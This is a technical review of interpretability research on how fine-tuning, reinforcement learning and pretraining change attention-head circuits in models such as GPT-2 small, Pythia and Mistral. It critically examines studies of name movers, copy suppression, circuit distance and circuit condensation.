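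A head has undergone a **change of role** if it does a different job given the same input. It may attend to a different kind of token, write a different kind of information, or send its output to different later parts of the model. The condition about input matters because changes in other heads can reverse a head's effect on the task without any retraining. When Wang and colleagues inverted the signals from the S-inhibition heads in the original GPT-2 small, the name movers attended to "Mark" and copied it. When they ablated the three name movers, L10H7, a negative name mover, began to raise the logit difference instead of lowering it.

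Evidence that a head has changed roles has to include what its weights do. For name movers, the copy score tests this by applying the OV matrix directly to the vector for a name. The version for negative name movers uses the negative of the OV matrix, and they score 98% on it, compared with 12% for an average head. Path patching can show whether the same later heads still use the head's output.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports evidence from the weights of a model with one layer of attention and no MLPs. Fine-tuning greatly changed the OV matrix of the head that handles the relation in a fact, but hardly changed that of the head that handles the subject. Before fine-tuning, the relation head's OV matrix linked each relation to the attributes that fit it. Afterward, it linked attributes of the same type to one another. Because the model has only one layer, no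 earlier head could have caused this change by sending different input.

### L10H10, from backup to name mover

The main example from training on correct sentences is L10H10, whose direct effect had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 after 3 epochs. Chhabra and colleagues found that the more this head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote that name, as with the original name movers. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they add that other heads compensate when L10H10 is ablated, as they do for name movers. They conclude that the head changed from a backup name mover to a name mover.

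This looks more like a change of strength, as defined above. L10H10 already attended and wrote much like a name mover before fine-tuning. Its direct effect then grew by a larger factor than the full model's logit difference, but the head kept the same function.

The change would be larger if L10H10 had also stopped acting as a backup. Ablating the name movers in both models and comparing how much L10H10's contribution increases would test this. Other heads compensate when L10H10 is disabled, which shows that it has become important but not that it has lost its old function.

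### Three corrupted datasets

Training on wrong or altered sentences caused larger changes. Chhabra and colleagues made three corrupted versions of the IOI dataset, each with 6,360 sentences, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 small on each with the same settings as before.

| Dataset | Example | What the sentence reveals about the last name | Effect on ordinary IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
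| Name Moving | "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | nothing | preference for "Rebecca" fades |
| Subject Duplication | "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Mark" | it is the repeated name | strong preference for "Mark" |
| Duplication | "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | it is one of the first two names | no significant change |

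### Random names as answers

In the Name Moving dataset, nothing in the sentence predicts "Stephanie". If the random names come from the usual list of 100, the best a model can do is give each name a probability of 1%. Any head that copies "Rebecca" to the end increases the loss.

After 3 epochs the model was close to this solution. For the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", its five highest logits were 21.70 for "Mary", 21.40 for "Elizabeth", 21.34 for "Melissa", 21.24 for "Christine" and 21.08 for "Stephanie". The correct name still ranked first, but it was only 1.35 times as likely as "Elizabeth", which does not occur in the prompt. This small preference disappeared with further training.

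Chhabra and colleagues traced the damage backwards through the circuit. The name movers no longer copied the indirect object, and the negative and backup name movers had deteriorated similarly. The cause seemed to lie one step earlier, in the S-inhibition heads. These now attended strongly to both names instead of singling out "Mark", which reduced the name movers' attention to both. Earlier in the circuit, the previous token heads and induction heads worked as before.

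The workshop version also attributes the change in the S-inhibition heads to the earlier heads, which path patching showed had too little influence on the S-inhibition heads' queries to direct their attention to the subject alone. This cannot explain a difference between the two models, because Wang and colleagues found no significant influence on those queries in the original GPT-2 small either. In that model, the earlier heads act through the S-inhibition heads' values and, to a lesser extent, their keys. A change in the S-inhibition heads' own QK matrices is a likelier cause, and it would be a true change of role.

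It is less clear whether the name movers changed roles. If the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from both names, the name movers will copy neither, even if their OV matrices are intact. Chhabra and colleagues don't report copy scores for the corrupted model, which would help to settle this. Another test would be to patch the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the original model into the corrupted one. If L9H9 then copied "Rebecca" again, it would have kept its role, and only its input from the S-inhibition heads would have changed.

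### The subject as the answer

Training on sentences that end in "Mark" had a much stronger effect. After 5 epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, or odds of about 64,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong name. The name movers now raised the logit of "Mark". Ablating the S-inhibition heads made no significant difference to the output, although they still had some influence on the name movers' queries.

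The model may find the subject without the S-inhibition heads because the subject's name occurs twice. According to the workshop version, the name movers attended to both occurrences of "Mark" as well as to "Rebecca". A copying head that gave all three positions equal attention would write "Mark" about twice as strongly as "Rebecca", without needing to detect the repetition. An even simpler rule, copying the last name before the gap, also fits the training data, where that name is always the right answer.

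Chhabra and colleagues did not test which rule the model follows. A prompt with three different names could test this, such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to". A model that copies the most recent name should answer "Tim", while one that relies on repetition should not give any name a clearly higher probability than the others.

The negative name movers also reversed their effect. L11H10 had lowered the logit of "Rebecca" but now lowered that of "Mark". Chhabra and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that name movers and negative name movers are "intertwined", with one group doing the inverse of the other.

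A study of the other negative name mover, L10H7, suggests a simpler explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what this head does on ordinary web text, not only in IOI. They found that it works in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. The head attends back to that earlier occurrence.
3. It lowers the token's logit.

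The head's weights are consistent with this mechanism. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, the head's QK matrix matched a query representing the token most strongly with that same token. For 84.70%, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Ablating everything the head did except this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

A head that suppresses whichever name the earlier layers predict has no fixed preference between the subject and the indirect object. Once the name movers predict "Mark", it should suppress "Mark" without any change to its weights. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers entirely control both negative heads in IOI, so this explanation plausibly covers L11H10 too. If so, the reversal results from the change in the name movers, and the negative heads have kept their role.

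Results from other models support this reading. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found copy suppression heads in the Pythia models that help with IOI because they lower the logit of the repeated name. Heads with the same role can thus help with a task in one model and hurt performance in another.

The name movers' reversal is harder to classify. L9H9 raised "Mark" and lowered "Rebecca". A shift in attention would explain why it raised "Mark", since a copying head raises whatever it attends to. It is less clear that a shift in attention alone could make the head lower "Rebecca", so its OV matrix may also have changed. A copy score would help determine this too.

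### Replacing the second subject

The Duplication dataset was meant to disrupt the heads that detect a repeated name. Chhabra and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the circuit at any length of training, and in the workshop version they report that performance on IOI did not change. They suggest that corruption works through the name movers, and that this dataset does not affect them because it targets only the detection and inhibition of the repeated name.

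The training sentences may be another reason. With "Tim" in place of the second "Mark", no name occurs twice, so avoiding a repeated name never leads to a wrong answer, and training does not push the model to stop doing this. The sentences resemble the three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used as a neutral reference for mean ablation. Copying a name from the first clause also remains useful, because the answer is always one of the two names there.

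The result therefore shows that detection survives a period of training that doesn't use it, but not whether it would survive training that penalizes it. Chhabra and colleagues also give no logit differences for this dataset, so the size of any small change is unknown.

### Is the damage local?

Chhabra and colleagues describe the corruption as localised to the circuit. Their main evidence comes from cross-model patching, in which they copied attention patterns and outputs from a corrupted model into the original. The heads that changed the logit difference most were largely those already in the circuit. MLPs other than the first layer's contributed little when patched one at a time. They conclude that training on wrong answers altered or suppressed existing mechanisms rather than introducing new ones.

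This test is somewhat biased towards the circuit because it patches activations into the original model, where the later parts respond mainly to the heads that already matter for IOI. If a head outside the circuit had changed, but only other retrained heads used its new output, patching that head alone into the original model would have little effect, and the test would miss the change.

Even so, the test found at least one new head, L8H11, which copies the subject in the model trained to answer "Mark". Chhabra and colleagues regard it as a repetition of an existing mechanism, since the name movers also copy names. But heads in the same layer run in parallel, so L8H11 cannot receive anything from the S-inhibition heads L8H6 and L8H10. It can use at most the two S-inhibition heads in layer 7. The corrupted model therefore has a route for copying the subject that bypasses part of the original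 circuit, which fits the finding that the S-inhibition heads had become unimportant.

Running the original 26 heads alone in the corrupted model would test more directly whether the damage is local. If it is, the heads should produce a logit difference close to −11.06. Chhabra and colleagues do not report this result.

Damage to one part of a circuit can also change the algorithm the circuit follows. After fine-tuning on examples where the subject, which is the repeated name, is the correct answer, the model still copies a name, but the step that kept the name mover heads from attending to the repeated name now has little effect on the output. If the model now copies the most recent or most frequent name, it follows a different algorithm using mostly the same components. "No new mechanism" is then a fair description of the individual heads, but not of the circuit as a whole.

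Chhabra and colleagues found a clearer reversal in the greater-than task. They trained the model on spans of years that run backwards, such as a war that lasted from 1713 to 1712. After 3 epochs the score had fallen to −97%, so nearly all of the probability was on earlier years. Most attention heads had dropped out of the circuit. L8H1 remained and still attended to the starting year and wrote it to the residual stream, but the layer 9 MLP now raised the logits of years before the starting year instead of those after it.

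At least one of the MLP's inputs thus kept its form while the MLP's output reversed. The MLP is therefore a stronger case for a change of role than the negative name movers, whose main input had changed. Chhabra and colleagues again call the corruption local, and they found no new heads. But the circuit changed a great deal, because it lost most of its heads and its main MLP's output reversed, even if all the changes were in existing components.

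### Which heads hold a role during pretraining

Heads also gain and lose roles during a model's original training. Tigges and colleagues tracked this in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160m, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. L5H9 was the main successor head, which raised the model's score for the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function near the end of training, just as L11H0 became better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

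Tigges and colleagues measured name movers by their copy score, which depends mainly on the OV matrix. L4H6 therefore probably stopped acting as a name mover because what it writes changed, and not only because its input changed. But they classified heads by thresholds, such as a copy score above 10%, so some apparent changes may be small shifts in score that happened to cross a threshold.

To check whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, they calculated a ratio for each of its three steps:

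share = effect of ablating heads with the expected role / effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step

The steps were direct influence on the logits, influence on the name movers, and influence on the S-inhibition heads. If heads with some unknown function had taken over a step, the share of its influence that came from known types of heads would have dropped. Name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct influence, and the shares for the other two steps were generally above 50%. None of these shares shifted dramatically once the circuit had formed, so in Pythia the roles persisted even when the heads filling them changed.

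Turnover can be even higher for other behaviours. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked the heads that a language model uses to recall facts. The heads specific to a single answer had an overlap of only 0.2 between the last two checkpoints. Such a large change between neighbouring checkpoints may partly come from unstable classification, as with the bootstrapped circuits in GPT-2 small.

Pretraining is only loosely comparable to fine-tuning because it uses far more tokens. L4H6 was a name mover for about 26 billion tokens, whereas five epochs on the Subject Duplication dataset total roughly half a million tokens. Fine-tuning reversed L9H9's effect so quickly because every sentence in the dataset trained the model to give the same wrong answer. The Pythia results give no reason to think that heads would exchange roles by chance in so short a time.

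### Copying before suppression

Early in pretraining, Pythia models go through a period when they prefer the repeated name, like the model trained to answer "Mark". *Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports this in all 15 training runs it examines. During this period, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could detect with 99% accuracy whether the name at the second "Mark" was a repetition, but Pythia-160m itself chose the right name only 41% of the time. The S-inhibition heads, which eventually contribute far more to the logit difference than the name movers, did not yet have much effect.

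The paper concludes that the model detects duplicate names before it learns to suppress them, but the probe is weak evidence for this because it reached about 89% even on a model with random weights. The probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

A stronger result comes from replacing the activation at the second "Mark" with one from a sentence without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip but lowered it by 4.13 after the model had recovered, so the original activation went from harmful to necessary. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, obtained nearly the same changes in Pythia-160m by inserting a random vector of the same size. The changes therefore came from disrupting the original activation, not from any information in its replacement.

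Dahiya and Blondin also identified the heads responsible for the dip. At its lowest point, when the logit difference was −0.753, a group of heads was copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing their outputs with an average over sentences without a repetition raised the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at the first "Mark", the heads' contribution followed the new name, which confirms that they copy the name they read.

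L8H9, the head that later suppresses the repeated name, was almost inactive at this point, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "Mark". That share rose to 85% a thousand training steps later and to 93% by the end of training. The head's direct effect on the repeated name's logit went from −0.03 to −1.34 and finally to −6.22.

The early Pythia model and the corrupted GPT-2 small both have active copying and little or no suppression, and both prefer the subject. The preference is far stronger in GPT-2 small, whose training rewarded it directly.

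To find out how much of the recovery came from L8H9's own weights, Dahiya and Blondin copied only its query, key, value and output matrices from the end of training into the early model. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same procedure with the corresponding head moved it 68% and 41% of the way.

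This kind of transplant could also settle the open cases in GPT-2 small. For L9H9, one would move the head's weights from the model fine-tuned to answer "Mark" into the original model, where the head receives its original input. If the head still copied "Mark", its own role would have changed. If it went back to copying "Rebecca", the reversal must have come from changes earlier in the fine-tuned model. If the copy suppression account is right, a transplanted L11H10 would suppress "Rebecca" again.

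## New connections and movement to other components

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit comes from tasks the model could already do, such as IOI in GPT-2 small. But people usually fine-tune a model on tasks it does badly, for which it may have no working circuit to strengthen. Several studies of other tasks and larger models report changes that look more like rebuilding: edges enter and leave the circuit, different heads become important, or the circuit shrinks. Whether these results contradict those from GPT-2 small depends a good deal on how each study measured change.

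### Arithmetic that the model did badly at first

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks the model did poorly on before fine-tuning. (This is not the group that traced the IOI circuit.) They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic, mostly with LoRA, and set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and tracing circuits. The table gives test accuracies for one LoRA setting.

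| Task | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 12 + 7 = | 46.9% | 96.7% |
| The same, up to 300 | – | 18.3% | 78.4% |
| The same, up to 500 | – | 9.9% | 68.3% |
| Multiplication and division | 26 * 15 = | 39.8% | 95.5% |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 18.8% | 91.2% |
| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201 for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 32.0% | 97.3% |

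Researchers ran EAP-IG on the original model and at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, each time keeping the 5% of edges with the highest scores. On most tasks the circuits recovered more than 80% of the full model's performance, even before fine-tuning. But when a model gets only 16% of number sequences right, a faithful circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers. That circuit may not contain a mechanism for continuing a sequence, so it would not be surprising if the circuit after fine-tuning used different connections.

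To measure the change, they defined a rate for nodes and another for edges:

change rate = (1/n) Σ_t (number that changed between checkpoints t and t+1) / (number in the initial circuit) × 100%

Here n is the number of intervals between checkpoints. On the three tasks Wang, Hu and colleagues highlight, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Both kinds of change became rarer as accuracy improved. Full fine-tuning gave the same pattern as LoRA, while IA3, which trains fewer parameters than LoRA, changed fewer nodes and edges. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises connections, whereas earlier studies had found that it adds components to an existing circuit.

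New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, the added and removed edges were concentrated in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. Each layer of Pythia-1.4B has about 19,000 edges entering or leaving it, so the concentration doesn't simply reflect a larger number of edges in the middle layers. But Wang, Hu and colleagues read the pattern off diagrams of the circuits and give no counts by layer.

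An "added" edge is an existing connection whose estimated effect has risen into the top 5%. An edge can drop out of the circuit without becoming weaker, because the circuit has a fixed size and each addition forces a removal.

The change rate also includes changes that are later reversed. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges, and 50 borderline edges are replaced by 50 others at one checkpoint, return at the next, and keep alternating. If both additions and removals count, 100 edges change in every interval, for a rate of 10%, yet the circuit at the tenth checkpoint is identical to the one at the start. Circuit discovery is noisy, so some of the measured change probably comes from edges switching back and forth in this way.

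### Why nodes may only look stable

Keeping 5% of the edges could by itself make the nodes look stable. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not report how many nodes their circuits contain, but the architecture allows an estimate. Pythia-1.4B has 410 nodes: 384 heads, 24 MLPs, the input and the logits. Counting edges as Hanna and colleagues did for GPT-2 small gives about 231,000. Five per cent is about 11,600 edges, an average of 28 per node.

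A head in layer 12 has about 540 outgoing edges. It belongs to the circuit as long as at least one of these and at least one of its incoming edges are in the top 5%. Individual edges can therefore enter or leave the circuit while the head stays in it. If the circuit initially contains 370 of the 410 nodes, at most 40 can be added, so additions cannot exceed 11% of the initial number, however much the model changes. The limit for edges is much higher because 95% of them start outside the circuit.

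The circuits may not contain that many nodes. Important edges tend to cluster on a few heads, and the original circuits cannot have contained every node, since some joined later. Even so, the fact that edges changed two to three times as much as nodes is weak evidence that fine-tuning acts on connections rather than components. To judge it, we would need the same ratio for circuits found in an unchanged model with two different samples of problems. If edges differed two to three times as much as nodes there too, fine-tuning would not explain the ratio.

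Wang, Hu and colleagues checked how stable their circuits are. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and traced the circuits again. The new edges overlapped with the old ones more in the original and fine-tuned models than in a model with random weights. However, they did not compare this overlap with how much the edges changed during fine-tuning. They also found that 357 of the 1,000 highest-scoring edges for addition and subtraction were in the top 1,000 for multiplication and division. They give no such count for one task before and after fine-tuning, so we cannot tell whether fine-tuning changed the circuit more or less than switching to another operation would.

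### An unfamiliar decision task in GPT-2

A model that starts out unable to do a task may still solve it with old parts. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, took a decision task from neuroscience and turned it into text for GPT-2, in the version with 12 layers of 12 heads. In the original experiment, an animal sees moving coloured dots, and a cue determines whether it should respond to their motion or their colour. In the text version, numbers describe the strength of the evidence:

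left = (1 − m)/2, right = (1 + m)/2, green = (1 − c)/2, red = (1 + c)/2

The values m and c vary randomly across prompts. With m = 0.4 and c = −0.2, the motion evidence is 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, and the colour evidence is 0.6 for green and 0.4 for red. The model should answer "Choose right" if the cue is motion. If the cue is colour, it should answer "Choose left", because green stands for left.

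Lin fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100 to 10,000 such prompts and also trained a copy from random weights. The copy needed ten times as many examples to reach the same performance, and the two models depended on different heads. When Lin ablated one head at a time, accuracy in the fine-tuned model fell most for heads such as L5H7, L8H3, L9H3 and L11H8, which mattered across different training settings. In the copy, only first-layer heads had a drastic effect when ablated, and those heads attended to the numbers in the prompt.

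The attention patterns of the important heads in the fine-tuned model were not specific to the task, and the same heads in the copy trained from random weights had not developed them. Lin therefore suggests that the patterns formed during pretraining and serve language in general. This is plausible, but comparing the two copies cannot establish it. Examining the same four heads in GPT-2 before fine-tuning would be a more direct test. Some of the heads may matter only because they help the model produce an answer in the right form, since the model sometimes chose neither left nor right.

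None of the four heads is among the 26 in the IOI circuit. If Lin is right, fine-tuning on a new task can use existing heads outside the best-studied circuit. This would be compatible with the arithmetic results, because a model could solve a new task by using its heads differently.

### Circuit Distance and Circuit Stability

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured change without a cut-off for edges. They fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for 10 epochs and examined the circuits at 20 points in each epoch. Their nodes are single weight matrices rather than whole heads, such as one that produces a head's queries or one inside an MLP. In most runs, the models also trained on multiple-choice science questions to preserve their general abilities.

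For each edge, the effect I is the absolute change in the model's output when patching replaces what the edge carries. **Circuit Distance** adds up how much these effects changed between two versions of the model:

Circuit Distance = Σ over edges of | I before − I after |

Chen and colleagues then divide by the largest range of effects observed, to make tasks comparable. They measure **Circuit Stability** within a single version of the model by tracing the circuit on two random samples, each with 20% of the task's data, and computing the rank correlation between the two sets of edge effects. A value of 1 means the edges rank in the same order in both samples, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

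The researchers compared tasks that Mistral-7B did well at the start (over 70% correct) with tasks it did badly (under 40%). For the tasks it did well, they also made sets of 500 examples that the model had answered correctly. The distances below are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Accuracy before | Task | Change in points | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs | Stability, attention | Stability, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
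| Over 70% | Gendered pronouns | +3.4 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Over 70% | Film review sentiment | +22.5 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Over 70% | Ambiguous references | +14.8 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 100% | Gendered pronouns | −2.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 100% | Film review sentiment | −6.9 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 100% | Ambiguous references | −5.9 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
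| Under 40% | Boolean logic | +39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Under 40% | Arithmetic | +32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Under 40% | Grammatical agreement | +29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Attention changed more than the MLPs on every task except gendered pronouns, where the MLPs changed slightly more. The changes were larger on tasks that the model did badly at first, but the distance was sizeable even on examples it had already answered correctly. The second task does not explain this distance, since training on a single task also produced one. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B only on a task for induction heads, the distance was 1.43 for attention and 0.64 for MLPs. With ten other tasks added, it rose to 1.85 and 0.86.

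A large distance between edge effects before and after training has been interpreted as migration, meaning that the mechanism has moved to other components, but amplification increases the distance too. Suppose three edges have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and training doubles them to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Before normalisation, the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, although nothing has moved. If the effects instead change to 0.05, 0.2 and 0.45, the weakest edge becomes the strongest, and the distance is also 0.35 + 0 + 0.35 = 0.7.

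Dividing by a single range for the whole task does not distinguish a circuit whose effects have all doubled from one whose strongest and weakest edges have exchanged effects. Stability does not distinguish them either, because the edges can keep the same order on every sample after all their effects double. Chen and colleagues would classify a large distance with high stability as an established mechanism that has moved. A better measure would first divide each effect by the sum of all effects in the same version of the model. Doubling would then give a distance of 0, and the exchange would give a distance of 1.

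GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI more than tripled in 3 epochs. If its circuit had only grown in proportion, its Circuit Distance would still be very large. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on IOI and found a distance of about 1.5 for attention and 0.6 to 0.7 for MLPs, whether they used 500 sentences or 100,000. Since accuracy rose by 28 to 36 points in these runs, part of that distance must come from connections that gained influence on the answer.

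Noise also raises the distance, because absolute differences add up instead of cancelling. The three tasks with the largest distances for attention also have the lowest stability, 0.45 to 0.53. Attention is less stable than the MLPs on every task in the table, so at least some of its larger distance could be measurement error. Chen and colleagues trace the distances on more data than the 20% samples, which should reduce the error, but they do not report how far apart two samples are when the weights are unchanged. Without that figure, the distances of 0.8 to 1.1 on examples the model already answered correctly are hard to interpret.

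### Heads that take over from other heads

Circuits do move to other components during pretraining. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the heads that make a verb agree in number with its subject. In Pythia-1B, L15H7 and L15H2 were responsible for almost all of this behaviour early on. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head and remained so until training ended at step 143,000, though L15H2 still contributed a little. No model in the study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end, and the leading heads often changed even after the behaviour had settled.

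*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports a similar change in the induction heads of three models that use about a billion parameters per token. In Pythia-1B, induction appeared after about 6 billion tokens of training. Some of the early heads later stopped performing it and others started, but the model kept the ability. A researcher who looked only at the finished model would miss the heads that had stopped.

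These results are stronger evidence of movement than a large Circuit Distance because they show one head losing importance while another gains it. However, they come from much longer training than most fine-tuning. In Xu's study, the same five induction heads remained over half a billion tokens of further training.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuning discussed so far is supervised, meaning that the model learns to predict a given text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two methods affect circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when it is trained on science questions.

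The circuits were found by training a switch for each of the model's 576 heads. Each switch can replace its head's activation with the activation from an altered question, such as one about another molecule. The training objective favours switches that make the model give the altered question's answer while replacing as few activations as possible. The resulting circuits were large, containing about half of the heads.

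| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of original circuit's heads | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – | – |
| After supervised training | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning | 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the circuit sizes. A random set of 265 heads is 46% of the model, so on average it contains 46% of the original circuit. Supervised training kept about 18 more of the original heads than chance would, and reinforcement learning about 49 more. The difference between the two methods is still considerable, but 68% is much less impressive when compared with chance.

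Rojas Nunez and colleagues present the result as a possible reason why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of earlier abilities. However, they traced circuits for chemistry, which the model was trained on, and measured forgetting on other tasks, such as common-sense reasoning and writing code. A change in the chemistry circuit could be how the model got better at chemistry. Linking circuits to forgetting would require tracing the circuits for the abilities the model lost.

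Reinforcement learning also started from the model that had already gone through supervised training, so the comparison is not between two separate methods. If the figures describe the same sequence of models, the share of original heads first fell to 52% and then rose to 68%, and reinforcement learning would have restored heads rather than preserved them. The difference could also come from the switches, since training them again on the same model might select other heads, and the paper does not report doing this. Elsewhere it gives shares of 59.0% and 72.5% for the two methods after two epochs. Its curves for both methods start at 100%, which does not fit a second stage that begins where the first ended.

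Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also found that supervised training and reinforcement learning change circuits differently. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematical problems and traced circuits every 100 steps with EAP-IG. Supervised training on worked solutions added many heads. About half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. Reinforcement learning added only a few heads at a time, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. In a related model trained on a stronger model's outputs, about two-thirds of the original heads and all the MLPs remained in the circuit.

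But their circuits before and after training are for different behaviours. The original model's clean text was the beginning of its usual answer, such as "To determine the", while the reasoning model's was the beginning of its thoughts, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may be new to the circuit only because the text is different.

Ablation gave mixed evidence that the new heads matter. Disabling about ten heads that had appeared during supervised training brought scores close to zero on several benchmarks. In the smaller of two models trained on a stronger model's outputs, disabling the new heads lowered the score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the larger model, disabling them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

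Reinforcement learning also seems to change the rest of the circuit. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activity along the connections between components in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects. So reinforcement learning may change how strongly a model uses its connections even if it adds few attention heads to the circuit.

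### Training a circuit to become smaller

A circuit can also change greatly when the behaviour hardly changes at all. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models so that a behaviour would depend on fewer edges. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG and cut the lowest 30%. A cut edge carries the activation from a corrupted prompt.
2. Train a small LoRA adapter so that the model, using only the remaining edges, gives the same output probabilities as the original model.
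3. Keep the cut if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text (a measure of prediction error) rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a cut half as large.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the table compares the result with the smallest circuit of similar accuracy that EAP-IG found in the original ("frozen") model.

| | Frozen model | After condensation |
|---|---|---|
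| Edges, out of 2,041 | 256 | 58 |
| Heads, out of 144 | 61 | 24 |
| Heads from the original IOI circuit, out of 26 | 25 | 17 |

(The graph has only 2,041 edges because it gives each layer's attention a single input instead of separate queries, keys and values for every head.)

The condensed circuit kept all three name movers but dropped nine of the 26 heads, including three backup name movers and the previous token heads. Its output probabilities were much closer to those of the original GPT-2 small than the frozen circuit's were. Across four behaviours and eight models, condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. They were smaller than the frozen circuits in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. One of the exceptions was subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the condensed circuit had 453 edges and the frozen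 one 240.

Better searching does not explain the reduction, because the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32 combinations when Senthil Kumar repeated the procedure with the weights fixed. Training the adapter alone, without cutting edges, did not concentrate the behaviour. The trained models depend on the condensed circuit. On IOI, removing only its edges from these models reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to guessing, while removing as many random edges left it at 98%.

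The behaviour stayed on familiar connections. The frozen circuit typically contained all the edges of the condensed one, whereas a random set of the same size contained 8% of them. Components also seem to have kept their roles, at least the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Swapping the information these heads pass to the name movers changed the answer as predicted on 93% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, compared with 64.5% in the original model.

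Condensation barely changed the models' behaviour on the tested prompts, but they lost some ability elsewhere. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Performance on harder IOI prompts also fell in three of the four model families.

Ordinary supervised training on the task also shrank circuits, to about half their size on average. This seems to contradict Chhabra and colleagues, whose IOI circuit in GPT-2 small grew by about 40% between 1 and 100 epochs. A larger logit difference might explain both results. Senthil Kumar looked for the smallest circuit that still ranks the right answer first often enough. If training increases the logit difference, the model can lose more edges before its ranking changes, so the smallest circuit shrinks. Chhabra and colleagues used path patching, which keeps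 heads with a large enough effect, and more heads meet that threshold when the logit difference is larger.

The frozen circuit also offers some evidence about how many nodes Pythia's arithmetic circuits contain. It had an eighth of the edges in GPT-2 small's graph, but those edges reached only 42% of the model's heads. If edges cluster as strongly in Pythia-1.4B, a circuit with 5% of them may leave out many nodes. This is only a rough guide, because GPT-2 small's graph is much coarser.

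### Sources of the disagreement

The studies differ in almost every respect at once, so no single comparison can isolate the reason for their conflicting conclusions.

| Study | Model and task | Accuracy before | Circuit discovery | Measure of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues | GPT-2 small, IOI | 99% | path patching | logit difference from the original heads | original heads account for most of the growth |
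| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B, entity tracking | 66% | path patching | accuracy with only the original heads | 88–97% of full accuracy |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, arithmetic | 10–47% | EAP-IG | edges and nodes that enter or leave | edges change 2–3 times as much as nodes |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, several tasks | under 40% to 100% | mostly EdgePruning (trained switches for edges) | total change in edge effects | attention usually changes more than MLPs |
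| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, chemistry | – | trained switches for heads | shared heads | 52% or 68% of the original heads |

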